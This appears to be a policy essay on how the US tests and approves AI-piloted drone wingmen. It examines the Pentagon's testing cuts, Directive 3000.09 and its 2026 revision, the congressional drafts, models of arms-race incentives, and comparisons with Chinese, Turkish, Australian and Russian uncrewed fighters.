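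The Pentagon plans to get its Autonomous Warfare Command running quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Officials are due to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. They want the command to have authority to buy equipment and some other powers of a military service.

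If those powers included airworthiness, the same headquarters might buy a drone, approve it for flight and send it to war, with fewer outside offices to wait for and fewer outsiders able to object. But a new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo's fallback is for the secretary to delegate the authorities he already has, which don't include permission to ignore Section 4171.

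The new command is unlikely to affect the first drone wingmen much. Its target date falls after the Air Force is due to choose its main mission software. The memo also emphasises cheap drones in large numbers, so the wingmen, which are $30 million jets that fly with F-22s, may well stay with the Air Force.

### Duplication or missed faults

Officials argue that the cuts remove duplicated work. The services' own test centres plan and run operational tests, and DOT&E reviews their work. In the annual report, Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, described efforts to eliminate duplication and to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing. For example, if a developmental flight has realistic threats and ordinary pilots, operational testers may not need to repeat it, which could save a lot of time without losing any evidence.

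Critics fear that troops will find faults in combat that testers would once have caught. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the committees that write defence policy, asked Hegseth to justify the "steep cuts", according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. They pointed out that Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of scandals, and that the Senate voted for it by 91 to 5. They also objected to his decision to classify weapons reports that had been public.

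DOT&E's results show that operational tests still find serious problems. In fiscal 2025 it judged only 4 of 11 systems (36%) fully effective in operation, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. It judged 3 of 13 (23%) suitable, a rating that covers areas such as reliability, safety and training, compared with 48% before. The samples are small, so these drops may not mean much. It may be more worrying that in 10 of its 28 system evaluations, DOT&E lacked the data to fully assess a system that was in early testing or already in early use.

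But the results don't show that a large DOT&E is necessary, because the services' testers might have found the same faults without it. The office judged 62% of the tests it assessed to be adequate, about the same as in earlier years. This is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because the cuts came with only four months of the fiscal year left.

The Pentagon has not been consistent about whether testing causes delays. When GAO reviewed weapons testing in 2025, the Pentagon and the Navy complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for late programmes. GAO replied that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late. It compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine", because tests often reveal that a programme's original plan was unrealistic. Three months after the Pentagon signed its comments on the review, its AI strategy listed testing among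 the blockers.

Combat sometimes provides the evidence that officials want. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. DOT&E found that they had worked as intended and removed the bomb from its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Relying on combat results was reasonable for a bomb that falls on a fixed target and that the Air Force had tested for years. It is a bad model for a drone wingman, because the first failure in combat could kill a friendly pilot and 14 successes are too few to show that failures are rare.

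The best test of the duplication claim would be to compare DOT&E's reports with those of the services' own testers. An auditor could take 20 recent programmes and list the serious faults in each set of reports. If the services had already reported nearly all the faults that DOT&E did, the officials would have a strong case. If DOT&E had found many that the services missed or played down, the cuts would be removing a useful check.

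The auditor should also record how long programmes wait for DOT&E to approve their test plans, and how many serious faults units report in their first two years with a new weapon. Shorter waits with no rise in faults would support the officials. A rise in faults would support the critics, especially if tests that DOT&E used to require would have caught them. But some faults will appear only against a capable enemy, so a low fault count after a few years of peacetime flying wouldn't settle the argument.

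For the drone wingman, outsiders would learn most from the operational test plan and the director's report on the results. From these, outsiders could see whether the trials included jamming and decoys, how many sorties used the final software, and which tests officials dropped. If both documents are secret, only Congress and the Pentagon can judge whether a faster approval came from less duplication or from weaker testing.

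## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the human decision to fire

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, some aircraft that choose their own targets must get senior officials' approval as well as pass the usual tests. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. A drone wingman that fires only when a person decides it should doesn't need this approval, so the directive matters most for later aircraft that may attack without a human decision.

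### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon is also operator-supervised if a person can supervise it and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

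The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose the moment to fire and guide the missile. An AI pilot could therefore fly better than any human pilot in the air force and still be part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. A commander might instead exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch an autonomous weapon and what it may attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the quoted phrase has no agreed definition. US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the situation.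 The Air Force has promised more than the directive requires, saying that a person will make every decision to release a weapon from a drone wingman.

### The testing demands

The testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, on every acquisition pathway. They therefore apply to any armed drone wingman, but not to an aircraft that carries only sensors.

Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. Testers must also look for unexpected emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly.

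The directive also covers software updates made after the initial operational test, which the statute on operational testing mostly doesn't address. Testers must check that an update hasn't weakened critical safety features. They must test each new "operating state", and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. These rules suit conventional software with a list of modes, such as search, intercept and return. They are harder to apply to a retrained AI pilot, which might keep the same modes but behave differently in all of them.

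The directive calls for an "acceptable" risk of unintended attacks while the weapon still does its job, but it does not set a maximum failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. Officials could therefore require 300 failure-free engagements or 30,000 without changing the directive.

### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

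Before development, the officials check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the intended limits, that the design accounts for the risk to anyone who isn't a target, and that the programme has an adequate test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the programme must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. It also needs trained operators, a final legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in service.

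The officials can't complete the second review without the test results, so if an autonomous aircraft arrives late, testing may account for much more of the delay than waiting for signatures.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if a change takes it substantially outside the original approval. The relevant changes include new algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. As with airworthiness, officials would have to decide in advance which software updates count as routine.

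The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover attacks on equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not attacks on people. A drone wingman that automatically shot down missiles aimed at the fighter it accompanies might not need senior review, as long as a person could stop it. A drone that chose which enemy radars to jam might not need review either. Programmes that use any of these exemptions are supposed to document the decision before development and again before fielding.

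In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. A programme that skipped the review would still have to meet the testing requirements.

### How often officials have used the review

The Pentagon has not published how many weapons have gone through senior review or how long the reviews took. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires it to report to Congress each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but those reports may not be made public.

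In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones. Bajak (2023) suggested in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme might force officials to decide sooner on lethal autonomy. Three years later, Just Security knew of no report that the US military had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it had also found no Pentagon statement that such weapons were not in use.

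Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because programmes might be avoiding the review because it is slow, or commanders might not want weapons that choose their own targets. The dates of each programme's application and decision would be more useful, particularly alongside the date its testing ended.

### Three aircraft

The directive includes a flowchart that shows which weapons need senior review. Applying it to three hypothetical drone wingmen with the same airframe and missiles would produce different results.

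**A drone that fires only on a pilot's command** is semi-autonomous under the directive and doesn't need senior review. The drone finds another aircraft, reports it and moves into position. The pilot identifies the other aircraft as an enemy and orders the shot. If the link fails, the drone holds its fire. This arrangement is closest to what the Air Force has described for its first drone wingmen.

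Suppose a pilot selects four enemy fighters flying together, and a drone decides which to attack first and when to fire. The drone is still semi-autonomous, because the directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group. It may continue the attack after losing its link, because the pilot has already chosen the targets. But the pilot can't select every aircraft of a certain model, because the directive does not count a type of aircraft as a specific group.

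The boundary becomes uncertain if the group breaks up. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Aircraft scatter much faster. A fighter flying at 900 kilometres per hour can travel 30 kilometres in two minutes, so a drone that lost track of it for that long could find it anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The drone would then have to decide whether an aircraft it found there was one of the original four, which in practice would be very close to selecting a new target.

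A drone that selects its own targets when its link is jammed counts as autonomous under the directive, even if it waits for a pilot's command whenever the link works and selects its own targets on only one sortie in a hundred. It therefore needs both senior reviews. The defensive exemptions probably wouldn't apply, because they require a person who can stop the weapon, and a jammed drone can't receive the command to stop.

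| Aircraft | Status | Senior review | What testers must show about its targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only on command | Semi-autonomous | No | It fires at the target the pilot chose, and only when ordered |
| Attacks selected targets | Semi-autonomous | No | It can keep track of those targets and recognise them again |
| Selects targets when jammed | Autonomous | Before development and before fielding | It can tell enemies from friends and civilians without help |

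The difference between these aircraft could be a few lines of code or a setting. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and attack targets by themselves, though their users have had a person approve each attack. The directive accepts such restrictions on use, but forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it into one, without approval.

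If the Air Force planned an autonomous mode for its current drone wingmen, the first review should have taken place before formal development. The June 2026 contracts already cover engineering and manufacturing development, and the Air Force has announced no such review. If it adds the mode later, the change will count as a modification under the directive and need both reviews.

### What human release saves in testing

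In the simplest form of human release, a human pilot identifies an enemy aircraft with their own sensors and tells the drone to attack it. Testers then need to show that the AI pilot attacks the chosen aircraft and no other, not that it can tell friend from enemy, which is a much broader claim.

However, a drone wingman may fly far ahead of its pilot and propose targets that only the drone can see. Its software then influences the pilot's choice, but testing the software can still take much less time than testing an autonomous aircraft.

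For an aircraft that selects its own targets, testers need about 3,000 clean engagements to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is wrongful. With human release, a wrong choice of target leads to an attack only if the software proposes it and the pilot approves it:

wrongful attacks per engagement = *p* × *q*

Here *p* is the rate of wrong proposals and *q* is the share of them that pilots approve. If *p* is below 1 in 50 and *q* is below 1 in 20, the product is below 1 in 1,000. Testers can show the limit on *p* with about 150 engagements without a wrong proposal. They can show the limit on *q* by giving pilots about 60 deliberately wrong proposals, mostly in a simulator, and finding that they reject every one. That makes 210 trials instead of 3,000. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so confidence in both together is at least 90%.)

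The reduction in testing depends on the pilot having information that the software lacks. If the pilot sees only a red symbol on a tablet, they have little reason to reject the target, and *q* could be close to 1. The software would then have to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 almost unaided, and testers would again need about 3,000 engagements. Staged mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones, because testers have to guess what the software will get wrong.

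A busy pilot is also likely to check proposals less carefully, so results from trials with two drones per pilot might not hold for eight.

### What human release costs when links fail

A drone that needs permission for every shot can't fire while its link is down. If the link works for 70% of a drone's chances to shoot, four drones can take only as many shots as 2.8 drones with perfect links. Jamming will probably be worst near the most valuable targets. If the link works only 20% of the time there, the four drones can take fewer shots than one drone with a perfect link, though they can still scout, jam or act as decoys.

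Waiting for a human to decide whether to fire takes time even when the link works. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each get 9 kilometres closer during a 15-second decision. That delay may not matter at long range, but it could decide a close fight.

The Air Force can recover some of this loss without fielding an autonomous weapon. A pilot can select a group of enemy aircraft while the link is working, and the drone can continue the attack if the link then fails. Ukraine used a similar arrangement in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields. According to Just Security, operators selected the targets, and the drones could adjust their course toward them after losing radio contact. Parked aircraft are much easier to find again than fighters that are trying to escape, so the operation is only modest evidence that the method would work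 in air combat.

The pressure to let drones choose their own targets will therefore be strongest where jamming is heavy and the enemy appears without warning. Testers will also find these conditions the hardest to reproduce.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. Ten days later, a Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

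The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radar missile were too broad. The signal that should have identified the jet as friendly had probably failed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had a poorer picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Combinations like this are easy to miss in a test. If three independent problems each arise on one flight in 25, all three will occur together on only about one flight in 16,000. Testers could examine each problem separately and still never see what happens when they coincide.

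The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,500. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly sorties would have a 5% chance of including a shootdown. Testers would need about 61,000 sorties, about 50% more than in the war, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

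But the board said exercises had already revealed the identification system's poor performance, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Longer tests would not have helped with this fault, because officials already knew about it and tolerated it.

The Tornado case is also a warning about human release, because the Patriot's crew decided to fire. They relied on the software's classification and had little time or independent information to question it, so *q* was high. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they also had better information. A runtime monitor would not have prevented the mistake either.

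A drone wingman will often have friendly fighters nearby, as the Patriots did. One that proposes the wrong target once in 20,000 encounters could pass every exercise before the first squadron receives it and still shoot down a friendly aircraft early in a large war.

Under the current directive, a supervised Patriot battery defending a base would qualify for a defensive exemption from senior review, but it would still have to meet the testing requirements.

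### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed the order to revise the directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on 5 June 2026, so the 90-day deadline was 3 September. Senator Gallego, who warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire, quotes the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also encourages the military to adapt commercial and open-source AI.

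Gallego asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. His question covered attacks by semi-autonomous weapons and attacks based on AI recommendations, so his concern applies even when a person decides whether to fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied enemy plans to provoke friendly-fire accidents, and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wrote before any revised text existed, so his letter is evidence of possible risks but not of what the Pentagon has decided.

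Just Security argued for a smaller update that keeps the existing categories. The Pentagon would define more precisely what counts as a specific target group and explain how the directive applies to AI that plans attacks but isn't part of a weapon.

The definition of a target group could matter more than any change to the review. If a revised directive let a pilot select "all hostile aircraft in this area" as a group, an aircraft that chose its own targets within the area would count as semi-autonomous and avoid both senior reviews. Its software and the risk to friendly aircraft would be unchanged. The new definition would save time only on approvals, unless officials also reduced the testing.

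The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Vincent mentions no new version in a 2 December report on the memo about the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing it. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about changes within 30 days, but does not require it to tell the public. The 2023 text therefore remains the best available guide.

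Revising the directive would probably not bring the first drone wingmen into service much sooner, because they don't need senior review as long as a person decides on each shot. Weaker testing requirements could help, but the Air Force would still have to convince its own commanders and airworthiness officials.

### The Senate committee's text

Congress may limit the Pentagon's power to change the directive. On 10 June, five days after the presidential memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria. If the draft became law, the defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by reissuing the directive.

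The provisions largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority included them in its draft. They would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, although that office faces deep cuts. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

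The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. But an aircraft that fights without a communications link would have difficulty meeting some of the committee's conditions. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, none of which is possible while the link is jammed. Read strictly, the text could rule out an aircraft that selects its own targets when jammed, though a looser reading might count limits set by a commander before take-off as supervision.

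The weapons would also have to keep records of their target-selection data and logic. Engineers can easily record what an AI pilot's sensors detected and what it did next, but recording why a neural network selected one target over another is much harder. This requirement could therefore add work to verification unless officials accept the sensor data and outputs as enough.

The draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be its most useful provision for verification, because near misses are much more common than shootdowns. If there were 50 near misses for every friendly aircraft shot down, a problem as rare as the one in 2003 would produce a warning about once every 400 sorties. Officials would still have to act on the warnings, which they failed to do with the Patriot's identification problem.

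The provisions were not law in early December 2026. Senate Democrats had blocked the defence bill in July in protest over the Iran war (ABC News, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. In mid-November, Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on weapons technology and Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House's documents but no text agreed with the Senate.

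The autonomy provisions could still change or disappear in negotiations between the two chambers. For autonomous combat aircraft, it matters most whether the final law keeps the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and the waiver for urgent military need. Without the exemption, even a drone that needs a human to authorize weapon release might have to wait for senior approval. A broad waiver would allow the Pentagon to skip the review in a crisis.

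## Whether competition between militaries relaxes testing

Officials would have the strongest motive to use such a waiver if they believed a rival was about to field similar aircraft first. According to the race argument, each side then cuts its testing for fear of falling behind, although both would be better off if neither did. Whether this is true depends on how damaging a failure would be and how valuable a lead is.

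### Two air forces with unfinished tests

Suppose two rival air forces each have a drone wingman that flies well but hasn't finished its tests. Each can field it now or test it fully first. An air force that fields early while its rival waits gains 10 points, and the rival loses 10. If both field early, neither gets ahead. Fielding early also adds a 20% chance of a serious failure, such as a collision with a crewed fighter, which would lose the air force 40 points. The average loss from that risk is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points.

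The table gives an air force's own result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| Field early | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

If the rival tests fully, fielding early is worth 2 to an air force and testing fully is worth 0. If the rival fields early, fielding early is worth −8 and testing fully is worth −10. This is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each air force does better by fielding early whatever the other does, but both end up at −8 instead of the 0 they would get if both tested fully.

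If a failure costs 60, the average cost of the risk rises to 12. Fielding early is then worth −2 against a rival that tests and −12 against one that doesn't, while full testing is worth 0 and −10. Full testing now pays whatever the rival does. In this example, early fielding pays only if

*p* × *C* < *L*

where *p* is the added chance of a failure, *C* is its cost and *L* is the value of the lead.

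Fielding drones before a rival has military value mainly if a war starts before the rival catches up. Suppose having drones that the enemy lacks would be worth 200 in a war, and early fielding gives a one-year lead. If officials put the chance of war in that year at 5%, the lead is worth 10. At 2%, it is worth 4, and full testing is the better choice even when a failure would mean a loss of only 40. For an air force already at war, the lead is worth the full 200, so it could rationally accept far greater risks.

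Officials who favour speed could also argue that *p* is small because the remaining tests would find little. According to an essay in Time on the wider AI race, whether racing makes sense depends partly on how much safety going slower would add. If the remaining tests would remove only a quarter of the 20% risk, skipping them would result in an average loss of 2, and waiting would be hard to justify.

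The example assumes that falling behind hurts as much as getting ahead helps. If falling behind instead means a loss of 14, while getting ahead still gains 10 and the risk subtracts 12, each air force does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to test could prevent a race and a false rumour of rushing could start one.

### Enmity, information and the size of the lead

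In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, but they also meant the model to apply to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

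A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. The enmity *e* is 0 if the teams don't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every capability, the strongest team takes just enough risk to stop the next one from overtaking it. If its lead is Δ, it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With *e* = 1, a team with a lead of 0.6 has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, and one with a lead of 0.3 has a 30% chance.

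The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 2, which means that dropping every precaution offsets a capability gap of half the possible range.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% chance of disaster | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

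Enmity and extra competitors add to the danger here, as most people would expect. Information does too, which is more surprising, because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks than one that doesn't know its own strength.

Later work complicates this result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, much like the threshold in the example above. But hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. Rivals that choose repeatedly can slow down in return for each other's restraint, as long as they can see it. Aircraft programmes last for decades, so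 the later model seems closer to the military case.

The older model also fits drone wingmen badly in two other ways. An air force that is second to field drones can still build a good fleet, and a crash mostly harms the air force that rushed. *To regulate or not* (2019) likewise assumes that players who skip safety precautions suffer the setback themselves, and that it becomes more likely the more often they skip them. Air forces therefore have a stronger selfish reason to test than AI companies do, if an AI disaster would harm everyone.

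In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denies that militaries are in an AI arms race, but warns that rivals who believe in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. The formula *s* = Δ/*e* shows how this could happen. If a country's true lead is 0.6 but its officials believe it is 0.3 because their rival looks stronger than it is, they will choose half as much safety as they would if they knew the true lead.

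*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that competition relaxes testing. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's previous choices. But participants in a game don't have to satisfy an airworthiness authority or an accident board, so the experiment is better evidence that competitors are tempted to take risks than that air forces will take them.

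### China

China's GJ-11 is a jet-powered attack drone shaped like a flying wing. An early version flew in 2013, and China paraded the GJ-11 through Beijing in 2019. It entered service in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026). Twelve years from first flight to service doesn't look rushed, although China could have skipped some tests without disclosing it.

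In September 2025 China showed several newer uncrewed fighters and wingmen on trucks in another parade. Governments choose what rivals see at a parade, and outsiders often can't tell whether an aircraft on a truck is a mock-up, a flying prototype or a production jet. China's published dogfight experiments also provide little evidence about these aircraft, because they used simulators and small drones.

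American officials who treat each new design in a parade as an aircraft in service will overestimate how close China is. Scharre fears this error, which would be easy to make because the GJ-11 shows that some Chinese designs do reach units.

### Turkey

Baykar, a Turkish drone maker, announced on 19 November 2026 that it had delivered the first three Kizilelma uncrewed fighters. The aircraft had first flown in December 2022. The testing is unusually easy to follow, because Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* gives dates from a company statement:

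- October 2025: first bomb-release tests
- November 2025: a missile hits a jet-powered target
- December 2025: two Kizilelmas fly in close formation using fleet autonomy
- May 2026: autonomous formation flight with crewed M-346 jets
- July 2026: a supersonic missile hits its target, and the aircraft releases bombs from its internal bay for the first time

The last of these came only about four months before delivery, which is fast, but the sequence is normal. The company reports that the three aircraft passed their acceptance tests. Acceptance tests only show the buyer whether the aircraft meet the contract, so they don't replace operational tests.

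Baykar counts 600 sorties in testing and training. Even if none had ended in a loss, they would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one sortie in 200 ends in a loss. If the three aircraft each flew 100 sorties a year, Turkey could lose one or two a year without contradicting that record. The aircraft and its software also changed over the nearly four years of sorties. Turkey must therefore have relied on other evidence or accepted a good deal of risk.

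Baykar describes the Kizilelma as the first unmanned fighter in operational service anywhere, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. The GJ-11 entered service earlier, but Baykar's claim could still hold if "fighter" excludes aircraft designed mainly to attack the ground.

Turkey's lead over the United States also depends on what counts as service. The US Air Force took delivery of an FQ-42 about 13 months after the type's first flight, while the Kizilelma took 47 months to go from first flight to delivery. The Air Force doesn't say its aircraft are in service, because it reserves that term for a later stage. Baykar says the Kizilelma has begun active duty, but three aircraft are too few for much more than training, trials and occasional missions.

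### Australia and the missile shots

Boeing's Australian branch developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force. The aircraft first flew in February 2021. On 8 December 2025, nine days after the Kizilelma's shot, an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile.

| Aircraft | Date of first air-to-air shot | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma | 29 November 2025 | Jet-powered drone | Hit |
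| MQ-28 | 8 December 2025 | Jet-powered drone | Destroyed |
| YFQ-44A | 10 July 2026 | Digital | Missile launched |
| YFQ-42A | November 2026 | Digital | Missile launched |

The Turkish and Australian shots tested more of the attack than the American ones because a missile had to find and hit a real target, though neither target could shoot back. The Kizilelma tracked its target with its own radar, according to Anadolu Agency, while the MQ-28 used data shared by a crewed F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft.

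In November 2026, more than five years after the MQ-28's first flight, Al-Monitor still counted Australia among the countries testing or preparing such aircraft. Judging by missile shots alone, the two aircraft should have entered service at about the same time. Australia may require more evidence, or it may have ordered fewer aircraft and felt less urgency.

### Europe

Most European wingman drones are still only planned. In 2025 Airbus and the American firm Kratos offered Germany a version of the XQ-58 drone with Airbus mission software, to enter service by 2029. Helsing, whose AI pilot flew the Gripen E, unveiled its own jet, the CA-1 Europa, and aimed to fly it in 2027. France wants a stealthy combat drone to accompany its Rafale fighters from about 2033.

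Certification can stop an uncrewed aircraft program completely. In 2013 Germany cancelled Euro Hawk, a large surveillance drone that could already fly, after officials found that certifying it for European airspace could cost another 500 million euros or more. No rival was threatening Germany in a way that made the drone seem urgent, so the case shows what testing rules can do when *L* is small. It would be informative to see whether German officials apply the same standard to a combat drone now that they worry much more about Russia.

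### Russia's S-70

On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik drone over eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is a large jet-powered attack drone that Russia designed to fly with its Su-57 fighter. It first flew in 2019 and had not formally entered service by then. The operators had apparently lost control of the drone, and the fighter's pilot probably destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory anyway, and Ukrainian specialists examined it.

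Russia's S-70 flight is the best foreign evidence that militaries will use such aircraft before they have finished developing them. But Russia was already at war, so the flight is weak evidence about what the United States or China would do in peacetime. Russia may also have treated the flight as a test under combat conditions. It has not published the requirements the S-70 had to meet, so outsiders cannot show that it waived any of them.

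A drone that loses its link near the front should turn for home, and engineers can test that behaviour over friendly territory. If the S-70 was lost because this behaviour failed, a fairly cheap test might have prevented it. But if Ukrainian jamming caused the failure, Russia might have found it hard to reproduce the conditions away from the front.

### Who certifies the aircraft, and who decides to fire

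Australia is more open than most countries about both questions. A military regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, oversees airworthiness. Its rules allow some uncrewed aircraft to fly without the full certification that a crewed fighter needs, under limits suited to the particular operation. This approach resembles the US system of restricted flight releases. In the December 2025 test, an operator aboard the E-7A was responsible for the MQ-28 and authorised the shot.

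France ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but kept the option of developing partially autonomous weapons under a commander's control. That policy will probably permit its planned combat drone.

Turkey's position is harder to establish from the announcements. Baykar's statement lists what the Kizilelma hit and with which missile, but not who gave permission to fire or what the acceptance tests required. An uncrewed fighter can have an operator on the ground who approves every shot, so the name "unmanned fighter" doesn't show whether the aircraft can fire without human approval.

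China endorses human control in general terms, but it defines an autonomous weapon narrowly. Breaking Defense reports that the Chinese definition covers only systems that have no human oversight after launch and cannot be shut off. A drone wingman that chose its own targets would not count as an autonomous weapon as long as somebody could recall it. Under the Pentagon's definition, the same aircraft would be autonomous and would normally need two senior reviews.

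These differences make the race harder to judge. An American official who learns that China has fielded an uncrewed fighter still doesn't know whether a person approves its shots. If a person does, the aircraft needed much less testing than one that selects its own targets, and its arrival is no reason for the United States to rush the more autonomous kind.

### Has a rival caused anyone to drop a test?

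American officials talk as though rivalry should change the standard of proof. Lawfare quotes Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means that the AI does what people want). He is in effect claiming that *p* × *C* is smaller than *L*. That might be true for software that sorts documents but not for a drone that flies beside an F-22, because the drone's failure would do far more harm.

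The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also refers to "the AI arms race". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the strategy treats the race as a settled fact without arguing for it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice", under which governments remove safeguards because they fear that China or the United States will dominate AI. He is writing about AI policy in general, so his article supports the claim that this reasoning is common, but not that it has changed how any aircraft is tested.

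A critic who claims that competition between militaries has relaxed testing would need to identify a test requirement, the date officials dropped it, and evidence that a rival was the reason. The US drone wingman programme offers no public example. Officials grounded the YFQ-42A after its crash until they had an approved fix, even though they had new powers to waive rules.

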